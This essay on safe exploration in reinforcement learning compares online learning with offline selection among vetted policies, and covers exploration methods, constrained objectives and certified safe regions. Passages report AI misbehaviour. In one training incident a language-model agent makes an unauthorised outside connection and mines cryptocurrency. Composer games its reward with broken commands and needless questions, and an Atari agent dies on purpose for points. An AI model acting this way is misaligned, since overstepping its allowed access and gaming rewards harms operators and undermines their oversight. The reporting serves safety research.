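# Exploring by Trying New Actions and Exploring by Choosing Among Vetted Policies: Safety in Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning

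## Two ways for a learning system to try things out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the consequences of actions. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots, traffic lights and language models. The program that makes the decisions is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. A traffic-light controller observes how many cars are queueing in each lane and which signal is green, then picks the next signal. The agent then receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was, and observes a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the numbers inside it.

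An *episode* is one complete run of a task: a game, a drive, one attempt by a robot arm to open a drawer. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. A policy with a high return may have to accept a low reward at some steps. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the example of a drone that works as a flying phone mast and is running low on battery. Suppose that hovering over a crowd earns 10 now and nothing afterwards, because the battery dies, while leaving to recharge earns 0 now and 8 at each of the next three steps. The usual formula weights later rewards a little less, by a factor γ for every step of delay:

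return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, hovering has a return of 10, and recharging has a return of 0 + 7.2 + 6.5 + 5.8 = 19.5.

The agent receives a reward only for the action it took, so it does not learn what another action would have earned. If it always repeats the best action it knows, it may never find a better one, but if it keeps trying alternatives, it loses reward on the bad ones. Textbooks call this the choice between exploitation (using what one knows) and exploration (finding out more). A simple compromise is to take the best action found so far on most steps and a random action on, say, one step in twenty.

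### The online loop

In online reinforcement learning, the agent's own current actions produce the data it learns from. The loop runs like this:

1. The agent observes the state, and its current policy picks an action, sometimes one whose effect is uncertain.
2. The environment yields a reward and a new state.
3. The learning algorithm changes the policy, so that actions with high rewards become more likely and actions with low rewards less likely.
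4. The changed policy picks the next action, and its choices produce the next data.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a loop of this kind that runs on a product in public use. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, a suggestion's average reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 0.25. The engineers let the model vary its behaviour at random, see which suggestions people accept, shift the model towards those, and release the new version. They have to release it before the next update because the mathematics of the update holds only for data that the current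 version produced. In September 2025, one turn of the loop took between an hour and a half and two hours.

### Selection among finished policies

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and takes no new actions. The *behaviour policy* is the person or system that produced the record, such as human drivers, an older controller, or a mixture. A survey that shares its title with Bista's book, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the usual definition and the main difficulty, which is that the learner cannot check a guess about an untried action by trying it. "Offline" is easily confused with "off-policy", which covers every method that can use data from a policy other than the current one. Off-policy methods often keep collecting new data while they learn, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "offline" to exclude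 such collection.

Offline training yields a finished policy, and nothing stops engineers from producing several. They can then explore by choosing among them:

1. Collect recorded experience from one or more behaviour policies.
2. Train N policies on the record, varying the algorithm, its settings or its random starting point. Each finished policy is a *candidate*.
3. Vet the candidates: put each through a set of checks, and discard any that fails before it acts in the real environment.
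4. Run one candidate for a whole episode and record its score.
5. Use the scores so far to choose which candidate runs in the next episode, and repeat. No policy changes at any point.

The online loop explores by trying actions, and it changes its policy as it learns. Selection explores by trying candidate policies, and it updates only a table of each candidate's number of runs and total score. The set of possible behaviours is therefore fixed before the first real episode, so selection can do no better than the best candidate, whereas an online learner may discover behaviour that appears nowhere in the record.

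Online systems can also test policies before releasing them, so the presence of checks is a poor way to tell the two approaches apart. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, engineers run a battery of tests for regressions, but these cover only that version, and another may follow within hours. This is still an online loop, because users' reactions to the current version change the policy, and the changed policy gathers the next reactions.

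### The comparison as Li and colleagues state it

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare the two kinds of exploration in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. In their setting, a human supervises the deployed system, and each candidate model's score is its return minus a penalty for every action the supervisor disagrees with. They propose to find the best candidate with a standard selection rule that favours high scores and few previous trials. This rule also explores, but they argue that it is safer than ordinary online learning because it tries out only well-trained models, "ensuring the quality of the exploration behavior", while online agents "may attempt dangerous or harmful actions to explore".

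The paper makes this argument in one paragraph, and its experiments do not test it. They compared the paper's rule with picking a candidate at random, picking the candidate whose own estimate of its value was highest, and using an oracle that knew the best candidate in advance. They did not include an online learner for comparison, so they cannot show how the number of harmful actions differs between the two procedures. All the experiments ran in simulators, one for walking and hopping robot bodies and one for city traffic, and the "human" supervisor was a trained policy. Even the recorded data for the robot tasks came from an online learner, which had spent a million steps on trial and error in the simulator.

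The argument also depends on the models being "well-trained". Li and colleagues want a supervisor because they worry that offline training is imperfect and that the resulting models may take dangerous actions. Their algorithm runs each of the N models it is given at least once, without vetting them first. Step 3 in the list above is therefore an addition, and it has to ensure that the models are well-trained, which Li and colleagues assume. Their own candidates show why this step is needed. On the hopping task, four of the five had average returns between 3,309 and 3,450, and the fifth had an average return of 39. Li and colleagues note that nobody could have obtained these figures during offline training.

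The reasoning is still plausible. A finished policy doesn't change, so engineers can examine it for as long as they like before it acts, and their findings will remain true. During online learning, a policy changes with each update, so earlier findings may no longer apply. How much this difference matters depends on what the checks can detect and the kind of harm involved.

### Harm where, when, and of what kind

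Writers on the safety of reinforcement learning use "harm" and "unsafe" for several things that come apart in practice.

How much a mistake matters depends on where the system learns. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games, and they remark that nobody minds if such an agent dies millions of times while mastering a game. To study accidents, they had to define some themselves, such as the Pong paddle coming near the bottom of the screen. Mistakes on a physical machine have real consequences. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used online learning to train a robot hand with sixteen joints, and each mistake took up robot time and required a reset and attention to the hardware. An operator with a foot pedal took over whenever the policy was about to drop the object or leave the workspace.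 Training on the real hand took so much time and effort that they trained each method only once per task, with one random seed, whereas Li and colleagues could average over five seeds in simulation.

A learning system can make some of its mistakes in a simulator. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, observe that a self-driving car learning by trial and error on the road would have to hit a post to learn not to. They build a simulator from recorded drives and let the unsafe driving happen there. (The "real world" in their experiments is a car-racing game, so "real" in this literature sometimes means only "outside the learned simulator".) *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) said that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex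 situation. People are the hardest part to simulate. Saunders and colleagues thought accurate simulation of humans was infeasible for many tasks, and that these were the tasks where safety matters most. Nine years later, Jackson and colleagues gave a similar reason for training on live users, which was that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Whether a system causes harm while learning does not determine whether its final policy is safe. Bista therefore lists training-time safety and deployment safety as separate requirements, and Yin and colleagues measured them separately. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled the robot for 1.8 percent of its steps at the end of training under their method, compared with 11.3 percent under the other method they tested. They then disabled the operator's pedal and tested the finished policies. Theirs succeeded in 19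 of 20 attempts and the other in 15. Training in a simulator addresses only harm during learning. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that the finished policy can still violate a safety requirement in use if the learned reward failed to capture it.

Selection blurs this line because running a candidate for an episode both puts a finished policy to use and helps the system learn which candidate is best. An accident in that episode is therefore both harm by a finished policy and harm during learning. According to Bista, online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot check its guesses about actions outside the record.

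The most important distinction is between a low average score and an irreversible accident. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable from the first day. The standard measure of success in online learning, *regret*, does not separate the two. Regret is the total score lost by not having used the best available option from the start, and the usual guarantee is that average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this guarantee assumes every mistake is recoverable. An accident that loses 1,000 points adds only 0.001 to the average over a million steps, and less over ten million.

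Plaut and colleagues instead let the payoff at each step be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and multiply the payoffs where the standard theory adds them. A learner with a 0.999 chance of getting through each step has an excellent average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. They also count the payoffs earned while learning and give no credit for ending with a good policy. They point out that much of the theory resets the agent at the start of every episode, which hides the problem because harm in one episode doesn't carry over to the next. Selection relies on both conventions. Li and colleagues also judge their rule by regret, and a rule that runs one candidate per episode assumes that another episode will follow.

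When a system learns online in the real environment, its mistakes can do real harm during learning, and nothing in the loop distinguishes a poor action from an irreversible one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the actions can do. Cursor's loops run on real users, and the worst harm Jain reports is distracting suggestions. Composer learned two bad behaviours in production. It issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded those cases instead of penalising them, and it put off risky edits by asking needless questions. The engineers found both problems and corrected the reward. A car or a surgical robot can take actions that leave no chance for correction, and Saunders and colleagues point out that, without prior knowledge, an ordinary trial-and-error learner will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar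 one.

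## Why an online learner tries harmful actions

An online learner has to try a catastrophic action before it can learn to avoid it. This explains the first accident, but in several experiments agents kept causing harm long after they first experienced the consequences. Sometimes the agent chose the harmful action at random. In other cases its estimate of the action was wrong, or its reward made the action worth taking.

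### Random actions, and a robot on a ledge

Researchers call the policy of mixing in an occasional random action ε-greedy, where ε (epsilon) is the share of random steps. With k actions to choose from:

probability of the best-known action = 1 − ε + ε/k

probability of each other action = ε/k

The random draw doesn't use anything the agent has learned. An action it has tried a hundred times and found disastrous has the same ε/k chance of being drawn as an action it has never tried.

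Suppose a robot crosses a ledge in 10 steps, and at each step one of its four actions makes it fall. The robot has already learned the right route, but it picks an action at random 10 percent of the time. Its chance of falling at any step is 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025, so it gets across with probability 0.975¹⁰, or 77.6 percent, and falls in about 224 of every 1,000 episodes. It learns nothing from these falls because it had already learned which action causes them.

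Lowering ε makes falls less frequent, and if the robot has nothing left to learn, ε should be zero. Otherwise, a lower ε also slows learning, and the robot keeps falling in the meantime. Suppose one particular untried action at the first step would reveal a shortcut. The robot tries that action with probability ε/4 per episode, so finding the shortcut takes 4/ε episodes on average. If the shortcut takes two untried actions in a row, the average is (4/ε)² episodes.

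| Random steps | Falls in 1,000 episodes | Falls before finding a one-action shortcut | Falls before finding a two-action shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 224 | about 9, over 40 episodes | about 360, over 1,600 episodes |
| 1% | 25 | about 10, over 400 episodes | about 4,000, over 160,000 episodes |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | about 10, over 4,000 episodes | about 40,000, over 16 million episodes |

Cutting the randomness ε to a tenth cuts the robot's falls in any fixed number of episodes to about a tenth. But the robot then takes ten times as long to find the one-action shortcut, so the number of falls per discovery hardly changes. For the two-action shortcut, falls per discovery rise more than tenfold, because the chance of two lucky draws in a row shrinks much faster than the chance of a fall. Whether a low ε is safer therefore depends on whether training stops after a set time or continues until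 the robot has learned the task. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a study of simulated robots, reports both the total number of falls in training and the number before the reward first reaches a threshold and stays there.

Engineers usually start with a high ε and lower it during training. For the game Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues had the agent act entirely at random for 25,000 steps, lowered ε steadily to 1 percent by step 1,250,000, and held it there until step 2,500,000. This schedule produces roughly 656,000 random actions, all but 12,500 in the first half of training.

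### Bonuses for variety and for the unknown

Many newer algorithms have no separate random step. They pay the policy a bonus for staying unpredictable, called an entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, trains the policy to maximise the average of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)

Here Q(s, a) is the learned estimate of the return after taking action a in state s, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes that action, and α is the weight of the bonus. For given estimates, the best policy under this formula takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). With α = 1, the policy takes an action whose estimated return is 3 points below that of the best action about once for every 20 times it takes the best one. If the gap is 10 points, it does so about once for every 22,000 times. This is safer than ε-greedy because the policy rarely takes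 an action that it has learned is terrible, but only if the estimate is right and the harm lowers the return by enough points.

An entropy bonus does not keep the total number of violations low. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran plain SAC on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. It averaged 74 violations of the safety limits when balancing a pole on a cart, 24 when controlling insulin doses, 2,437 when flying a drone and 1,896 when steering a four-legged robot. Their own version, in which a cautious controller gradually takes over near the limits, had none on any task. Plain SAC also performed worse on the drone task, finishing with an average return of 0.6, against 741 for the version with the controller. These counts do not separate the effect of the entropy bonus from the other causes of harm.

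Another family of methods favours actions that the agent knows little about. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the action with the highest score, where

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

and n is the number of times the agent has tried this action in t trials. After 100 trials, an action that averaged 0.8 over 90 of them scores 0.8 + 0.32 = 1.12. An action that averaged 0 over two trials scores 2.15, so the agent picks it again. For an untried action the bonus is infinite, and the rule therefore tries everything at least once.

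Trying a new action is sensible when every reward lies between 0 and 1, because one more trial can lose at most 1 point. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the lower limit. In its model, the agent observes an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, for a reward of at most 1. In the example used for the proof, the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from familiar inputs and L sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Compared with the best choice, an agent that always commits in the first round has an expected loss of at least L·E‖x‖ − 1 in that round, where E‖x‖ is the average distance. If very distant inputs are common enough to make that average infinite, the expected loss from the first round alone is infinite too. An infinite average is an extreme assumption, but a large finite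 average also makes the expected loss from the first trial very large.

### Wrong estimates, and estimates that go wrong again

An agent with no randomness and no exploration bonus can still choose a harmful action. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions whose values it has overestimated. Suppose four actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. At least one estimate is +1 in 15 cases out of 16, so the agent usually expects 1 point from an action worth nothing. In the same way, it can choose a dangerous action because it has overestimated that action's value. An online learner corrects its estimate after the bad outcome, but by then it has already done the harm.

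Neural networks add a further problem, because an update that improves the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Saunders and colleagues found that their agents could learn that an action was disastrous and later forget it. In Pong, they set one agent's penalty for entering the forbidden zone higher than any return it could earn in an episode, so entering was never worthwhile. A human blocked its attempts at first and then stopped. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of violations levelled off above zero.

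To find out why, they took an agent whose catastrophic actions were still blocked and counted its attempts under four settings:

| | Actions drawn from the policy's probabilities | Most probable action every time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning continues | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued gave a higher rate, but switching off learning lowered it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting the penalty. While it avoided the zone, it gathered no new examples, and the network gradually lost what it had learned from the old ones. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the network's probability of a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

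This evidence comes from a single simple game, but it is directly relevant to the comparison with finished policies. A candidate policy trained offline no longer learns while it runs, so it cannot forget, though it may already have learned the wrong thing.

### Rewards that leave the harm out

An agent can also do harm because a harmful action earns the most reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful driving completes 6 trips a day without a collision, while reckless driving completes 10 trips with one collision. At 10 a trip, careful driving earns 60, and reckless driving earns 100 minus the fine. Any fine below 40 makes reckless driving the higher-earning policy, and more training will only make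 the agent better at driving that way.

The usual way to include harm in the reward is to subtract a penalty:

new reward = task reward − w × harm

The weight w is hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that nobody can work out before training which weight will produce a given level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Even when the weight leads to a safe final policy, the agent can still cause harm during training.

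In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three Atari games. In Pong, the score gives an agent no reason to stay out of the zone that the researchers had forbidden. In Road Runner, the agent learned to die on purpose, because dying at a precise moment sent it back to replay part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. Without oversight, it died about once every 200 frames.

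Ray and colleagues built 18 simulated environments in which one of three robots had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards, and trained each algorithm three times in each environment. Every step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the total cost. They divided that total by the number of steps in the entire training run, so early accidents counted as much as late ones. They scaled the results so that PPO, a standard online algorithm whose reward contained no cost information, had a cost rate and a return of 1. A version of PPO that raised its penalty whenever costs exceeded a budget had a cost rate of 0.245, but its return fell to 0.24. These relative figures show how much harm the penalty removed but not how many collisions remained. Ray and colleagues also concede that averaging over a very long run can hide a high rate of accidents at the start.

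*MC-CPO* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated tutor whose reward measures engagement. Over ten seeds, the tutor trained without constraints reached a return of 0.999, almost the maximum, and violated the teaching constraints in nearly every episode. The constrained tutor reached 0.600, close to what theory predicts for a safe policy in that environment. The unconstrained tutor did not learn to avoid violations because they increased its reward.

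Penalizing collisions did not stop a driving agent from causing them in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a comparison of driving agents. The agent, one of the baselines, was rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions and poor steering. It drove faster on average than any other baseline, and during training it had 2.71 collisions per kilometre.

A learner's reward can rise while it keeps causing harm. In *Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces* (2025), a drone learning to fly through ducts raised its average reward from 2,000 to 5,400 over 650,000 training steps, but it still crashed in essentially every episode and never finished the course. Its reward rose because it was getting a little further before it crashed.

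An algorithm that learns faster can also be less safe. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) compares algorithms that are supposed to keep costs within a limit. One algorithm, P3O, learned faster than two more cautious methods on five of eight tasks, but it overshot the limit most on seven. On a task with a humanoid body, its average cost during training was more than twice the limit.

### Unauthorised actions by a language-model agent

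The agents in these experiments had a handful of actions or a few motor controls. A language-model agent that can run code can take far more actions, and its designers cannot list the harmful ones in advance. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team linked to Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model for software tasks, in an environment meant to isolate it.

The first warning came when the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred across several training runs. They then compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had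 opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted computing capacity to mining. Neither action was requested in any prompt or needed for the tasks.

In response, the team sorted the problems they found in their data into three categories, which were safety and security, staying within human-set limits, and honesty about what the agent was doing. They then built a system that plants security hazards in ordinary tasks, and produced examples of completing those tasks safely to use in later training.

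The team attributes the behaviour to the agent's autonomous use of tools under reinforcement learning. Their logs are good evidence that the agent started these actions itself, but weaker evidence about the role of training, because the team reports no comparison of the model's behaviour before and after it. A language model picks its output from a probability distribution, so it could have produced some of these actions without being rewarded for them. The incident shows that an isolated training environment can fail to contain the agent's mistakes, and that the developers may learn of the failure from a firewall.

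### Why only a trial can settle the question

Engineers can lower ε, correct a reward or switch off learning. They cannot so easily remove the harm that comes from ignorance. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent learns what an action does only by taking it.
2. It has no other knowledge of an untried action, which could be excellent or disastrous.
3. Until the agent takes the action, everything it observes is the same in both cases.
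4. The agent's choices depend only on what it has observed and on chance.

So the probability p that the agent ever tries the action is the same whether the action is excellent or disastrous. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of D, and never finding an excellent action causes a loss of G. The expected loss is then pD if the action is disastrous and (1 − p)G if it is excellent. An agent that never tries the action loses G if it is excellent, and an agent that always tries it loses D if it is disastrous. No rule for choosing actions does well in both cases. Liaw and Plaut call this the "Heaven or Hell problem".

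They also prove a quantitative version. Suppose that in each of T rounds the input is at distance T from anything familiar. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 1 − LT, a large loss, in the other. An agent that never commits loses T points in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the second. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent's expected loss therefore grows in proportion to T whether or not it ever commits. Never committing avoids the large loss, but the average regret per round stays large.

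A single trial may also not be enough for an agent to learn whether an action is harmful. If an action causes a disaster one time in 1,000, an agent that takes it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no disaster.

The second premise is the weakest, since few real learners know nothing. Saunders and colleagues point out that chemists avoid some chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to, because they understand chemistry. An agent with a good model of its environment might likewise predict a disaster from what it learned in safe places. Liaw and Plaut get their positive results by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes, so a trial near familiar inputs gives some information about inputs slightly further away. The first premise can also fail if a human adviser or a record of other people's experience supplies the missing information. An offline learner has such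 a record, but it knows no more than an online learner about actions that don't appear in the record.

### What a guarantee of optimal behaviour costs

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent with a strong enough guarantee of eventually acting optimally cannot explore dangerous places only sparingly, however clever it is.

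In their setting the environment never restarts, and what happens next may depend on the whole history so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. V^π(h) is the discounted future reward that a policy π can expect after history h, scaled so that 1 means maximum reward forever, and V*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

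V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1.

This is a weaker requirement than low regret because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that falls into a pit and then does as well as possible there still meets the requirement.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. An event, such as the destruction of the agent, is accessible if the agent keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which some fixed sequence of behaviour would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or stop being accessible.

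The proof extends the information argument. Suppose the agent gives up on some behaviour after a certain number of tries. Consider a second environment, identical to the real one except that the next try would bring maximum reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two, so it gives up in the second environment too. There it keeps missing the maximum reward, so its value never approaches the optimum, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent therefore has to keep trying every behaviour forever. If each try has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7 percent, and that chance shrinks towards zero as the tries continue.

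The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it covers only agents with this very strong guarantee. Most deployed learners have nothing like it. Cohen and colleagues note that ε-greedy with a shrinking ε can fail to ever discover rare features of an environment, and that UCB has no obvious extension to environments this general. An ordinary online learner could therefore stop exploring before anything terrible happens.

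The second outcome, in which the event stops being accessible, also covers very different cases. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", since in the real world it would have lost much of its power to act. But a robot arm behind a solid barrier can no longer hit a worker, which is what its owners want. The theorem is most worrying for agents that act widely in the world, where nobody can fence off every danger.

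Like Plaut and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues criticise theory that treats every mistake as recoverable. The theory they focus on assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other. Methods that depend on this assumption may fail badly where it is false.

### Settling for less than the optimum

The agent in the theorem has to keep exploring because it must do well in every possible environment, including one where jumping off a cliff is rewarded on the thousandth try. Without this requirement, an agent can reasonably stop exploring, as in an example from Cohen and colleagues where the agent weighs possibilities by their probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

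At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for playing safe, so the agent should try it. Suppose it gets no reward, tries again at step 100, and still gets none. The probability that the action will never give a reward is now 102/103. Another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent should stop. It may miss a large reward, but playing safe is the better choice given its evidence.

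An agent's decision to stop is only as good as its initial beliefs. If it starts out thinking a dangerous action is probably fine, it will try that action early, before it has any reason for caution. Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent that leaves its exploring to a mentor, such as a human pilot or an existing controller. The agent asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from the result, and it asks less often as it learns. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. However, it may never discover an excellent action that the mentor doesn't try, and a reckless mentor will explore recklessly.

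## What it takes to explore safely inside the loop

A mentor gives an agent knowledge that the agent did not have to gain by trial and error. Other methods of safe exploration supply such knowledge in other forms, such as a list of safe places or a cautious controller that can take over. Several come with a proof that the agent stays safe while it learns, but the definition of "safe" varies between proofs.

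### What "safe" can mean

Most researchers in this field measure harm separately from reward. At each step the environment yields a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and engineers set a cost budget d for the episode. This setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of the states S, the actions A, the probabilities p of reaching each new state, the reward r, the cost c, the discount factor γ, the distribution ρ₀ of starting states, and the budget d. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find the policy π that

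maximises J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. A budget is easier to choose than a penalty weight, because "at most 0.1 collisions per episode" has a plain meaning.

An online learner runs a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_N, one per episode, and engineers can ask for safety in at least three ways:

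- Safe at the end: the final policy is within the budget, J_c(π_N) ≤ d.
- Safe in every episode: J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n from 1 to N.
- Never in a forbidden state: with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent enters no forbidden state at any step of any episode. Here δ is a small chance of failure, such as 0.05.

Take a delivery cart in a warehouse, with invented numbers. Its short route earns 10 and has a 50 percent chance of one collision. Its long route earns 6 and never has a collision. The budget is 0.1 collisions per episode. The cart learns with a *primal-dual* method, which subtracts w × cost from the reward and adjusts the weight w after each episode:

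new w = w + 0.1 × (average cost of the current policy − budget)

The weight w starts at 0. The short route is worth 10 − 0.5w, so the cart takes it whenever w is below 8. Each time it does, w rises by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.04, so the cart takes the short route in all of the first 200 episodes. It has about 100 collisions, where a policy exactly on budget would have had 20. After that, w stays close to 8, and the cart takes the short route in one episode out of five. The engineers release a final policy that picks the short route with probability 0.2. This policy averages 0.1 collisions per episode, which meets the budget, although the cart was far over budget for the first 200 episodes of training.

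A more cautious cart could pick the short route with probability 0.2 from the start. Its policy would count as safe in every episode, yet one episode in ten would still include a collision. To avoid collisions entirely, a cart must always take the long route, and to choose that it must already know something about the routes.

An average also hides how harm is distributed. A policy that scrapes a wall once in every episode has the same average cost as one that scrapes it 100 times in one episode out of 100. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish a limit on average cost from a limit on the probability of an accident. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that connects them:

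probability of at least one unsafe step ≤ average number of unsafe steps

A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode thus keeps the chance of an accident at or below 1 percent. But it also rules out the policy with 100 scrapes in one episode out of 100, which has a 1 percent chance of an accident but averages 1 unsafe step per episode, 100 times the budget. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with stricter constraints, which must hold with probability 1, even during training.

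The choice of cost function matters too, since a good total outcome can hide harm to individuals. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients and two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient does worse than with medication. Surgery at only the first decision gives a total of 29 and halves the rate of harm. Measuring this harm requires estimating what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment, which no record contains.

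### Penalties, and updates that respect a budget

The cart's penalty works because cost adds up over an episode just as reward does. For any weight w,

average return with the penalty = J_r(π) − w × J_c(π)

so any ordinary algorithm can train on the penalised reward. Engineers need no prior knowledge of the environment, only a signal that registers harm and a budget. The drawback is that the learner finds the right weight by going over the budget. Mestres and colleagues note that primal-dual methods and several related ones generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

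Their own method restricts each update instead. Let V be the current policy's average cost minus the budget, so that a safe policy has V ≤ 0. The method finds the change ξ to the network that is closest to the one the reward alone would favour, among those that satisfy

αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

To first order, ∇V·ξ is how much the change would raise the cost, and α and β are positive constants. When a policy is well under budget, V is very negative and the update may raise the cost somewhat, but when a policy is exactly on budget, V = 0 and any update has to lower the cost. If the first policy is safe, with high probability no later policy exceeds the budget by more than a small margin, which comes from errors in estimating V and ∇V. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess over budget shrinks towards that margin as the policy is updated.

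These estimates come from running the current policy many times. Suppose the budget limits the probability of a collision, and engineers want sampling to add at most 0.05 to the margin, with 95 percent confidence over 1,000 updates. One of the theorem's two conditions on sample size then requires about 9,000 runs per update. Lowering the 0.05 to 0.005 raises the requirement to about 900,000 runs. Under the other condition, the required number of runs also grows with the number of parameters in the network. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and then transferred them to a humanoid robot and a small drone. They say their implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

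Other methods begin with a baseline policy that stays under the budget by a known amount. Liaw and Plaut observe that such a baseline, together with a cap on the harm possible at each step, lets an agent explore aggressively some of the time. Suppose the baseline has an average cost of 0.02 per episode, the budget is 0.1, and no policy can have a cost above 1. The agent can then run an unknown policy in 8 percent of episodes, chosen at random, because 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 1 is just under 0.1. Every episode is safe by the average-cost definition, even if the unknown policy collides every time it runs. This calculation is impossible without a cap on harm.

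### Certified ground that grows

To keep an agent out of forbidden states altogether, engineers need to know more in advance. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, present CoLSAFE-MDP, an algorithm for an agent that moves around a grid, such as a rover on Mars. Each location s has a safety value g(s) that must not fall below a threshold h. The agent does not know g, but it receives a noisy measurement of g wherever it stands. Before it starts, it must have:

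- a set of starting locations that are safe;
- the location to which each action leads;
- a limit L on how much g can change per unit of distance, called a Lipschitz constant;
- a bound on the noise in the measurements.

The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate g at each location from the measurements within a distance λ, with a margin of error. The margin is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate.
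2. Subtract the margin to get a lower bound l(s). Certify a location s if some location s′ that is already certified has l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. Drop any new location that the agent cannot reach from certified ground, or from which it cannot get back.
4. Travel over certified ground to an edge location where g is most uncertain, and measure there.

When the uncertainty is low enough everywhere on certified ground, the agent stops expanding and looks for reward inside it.

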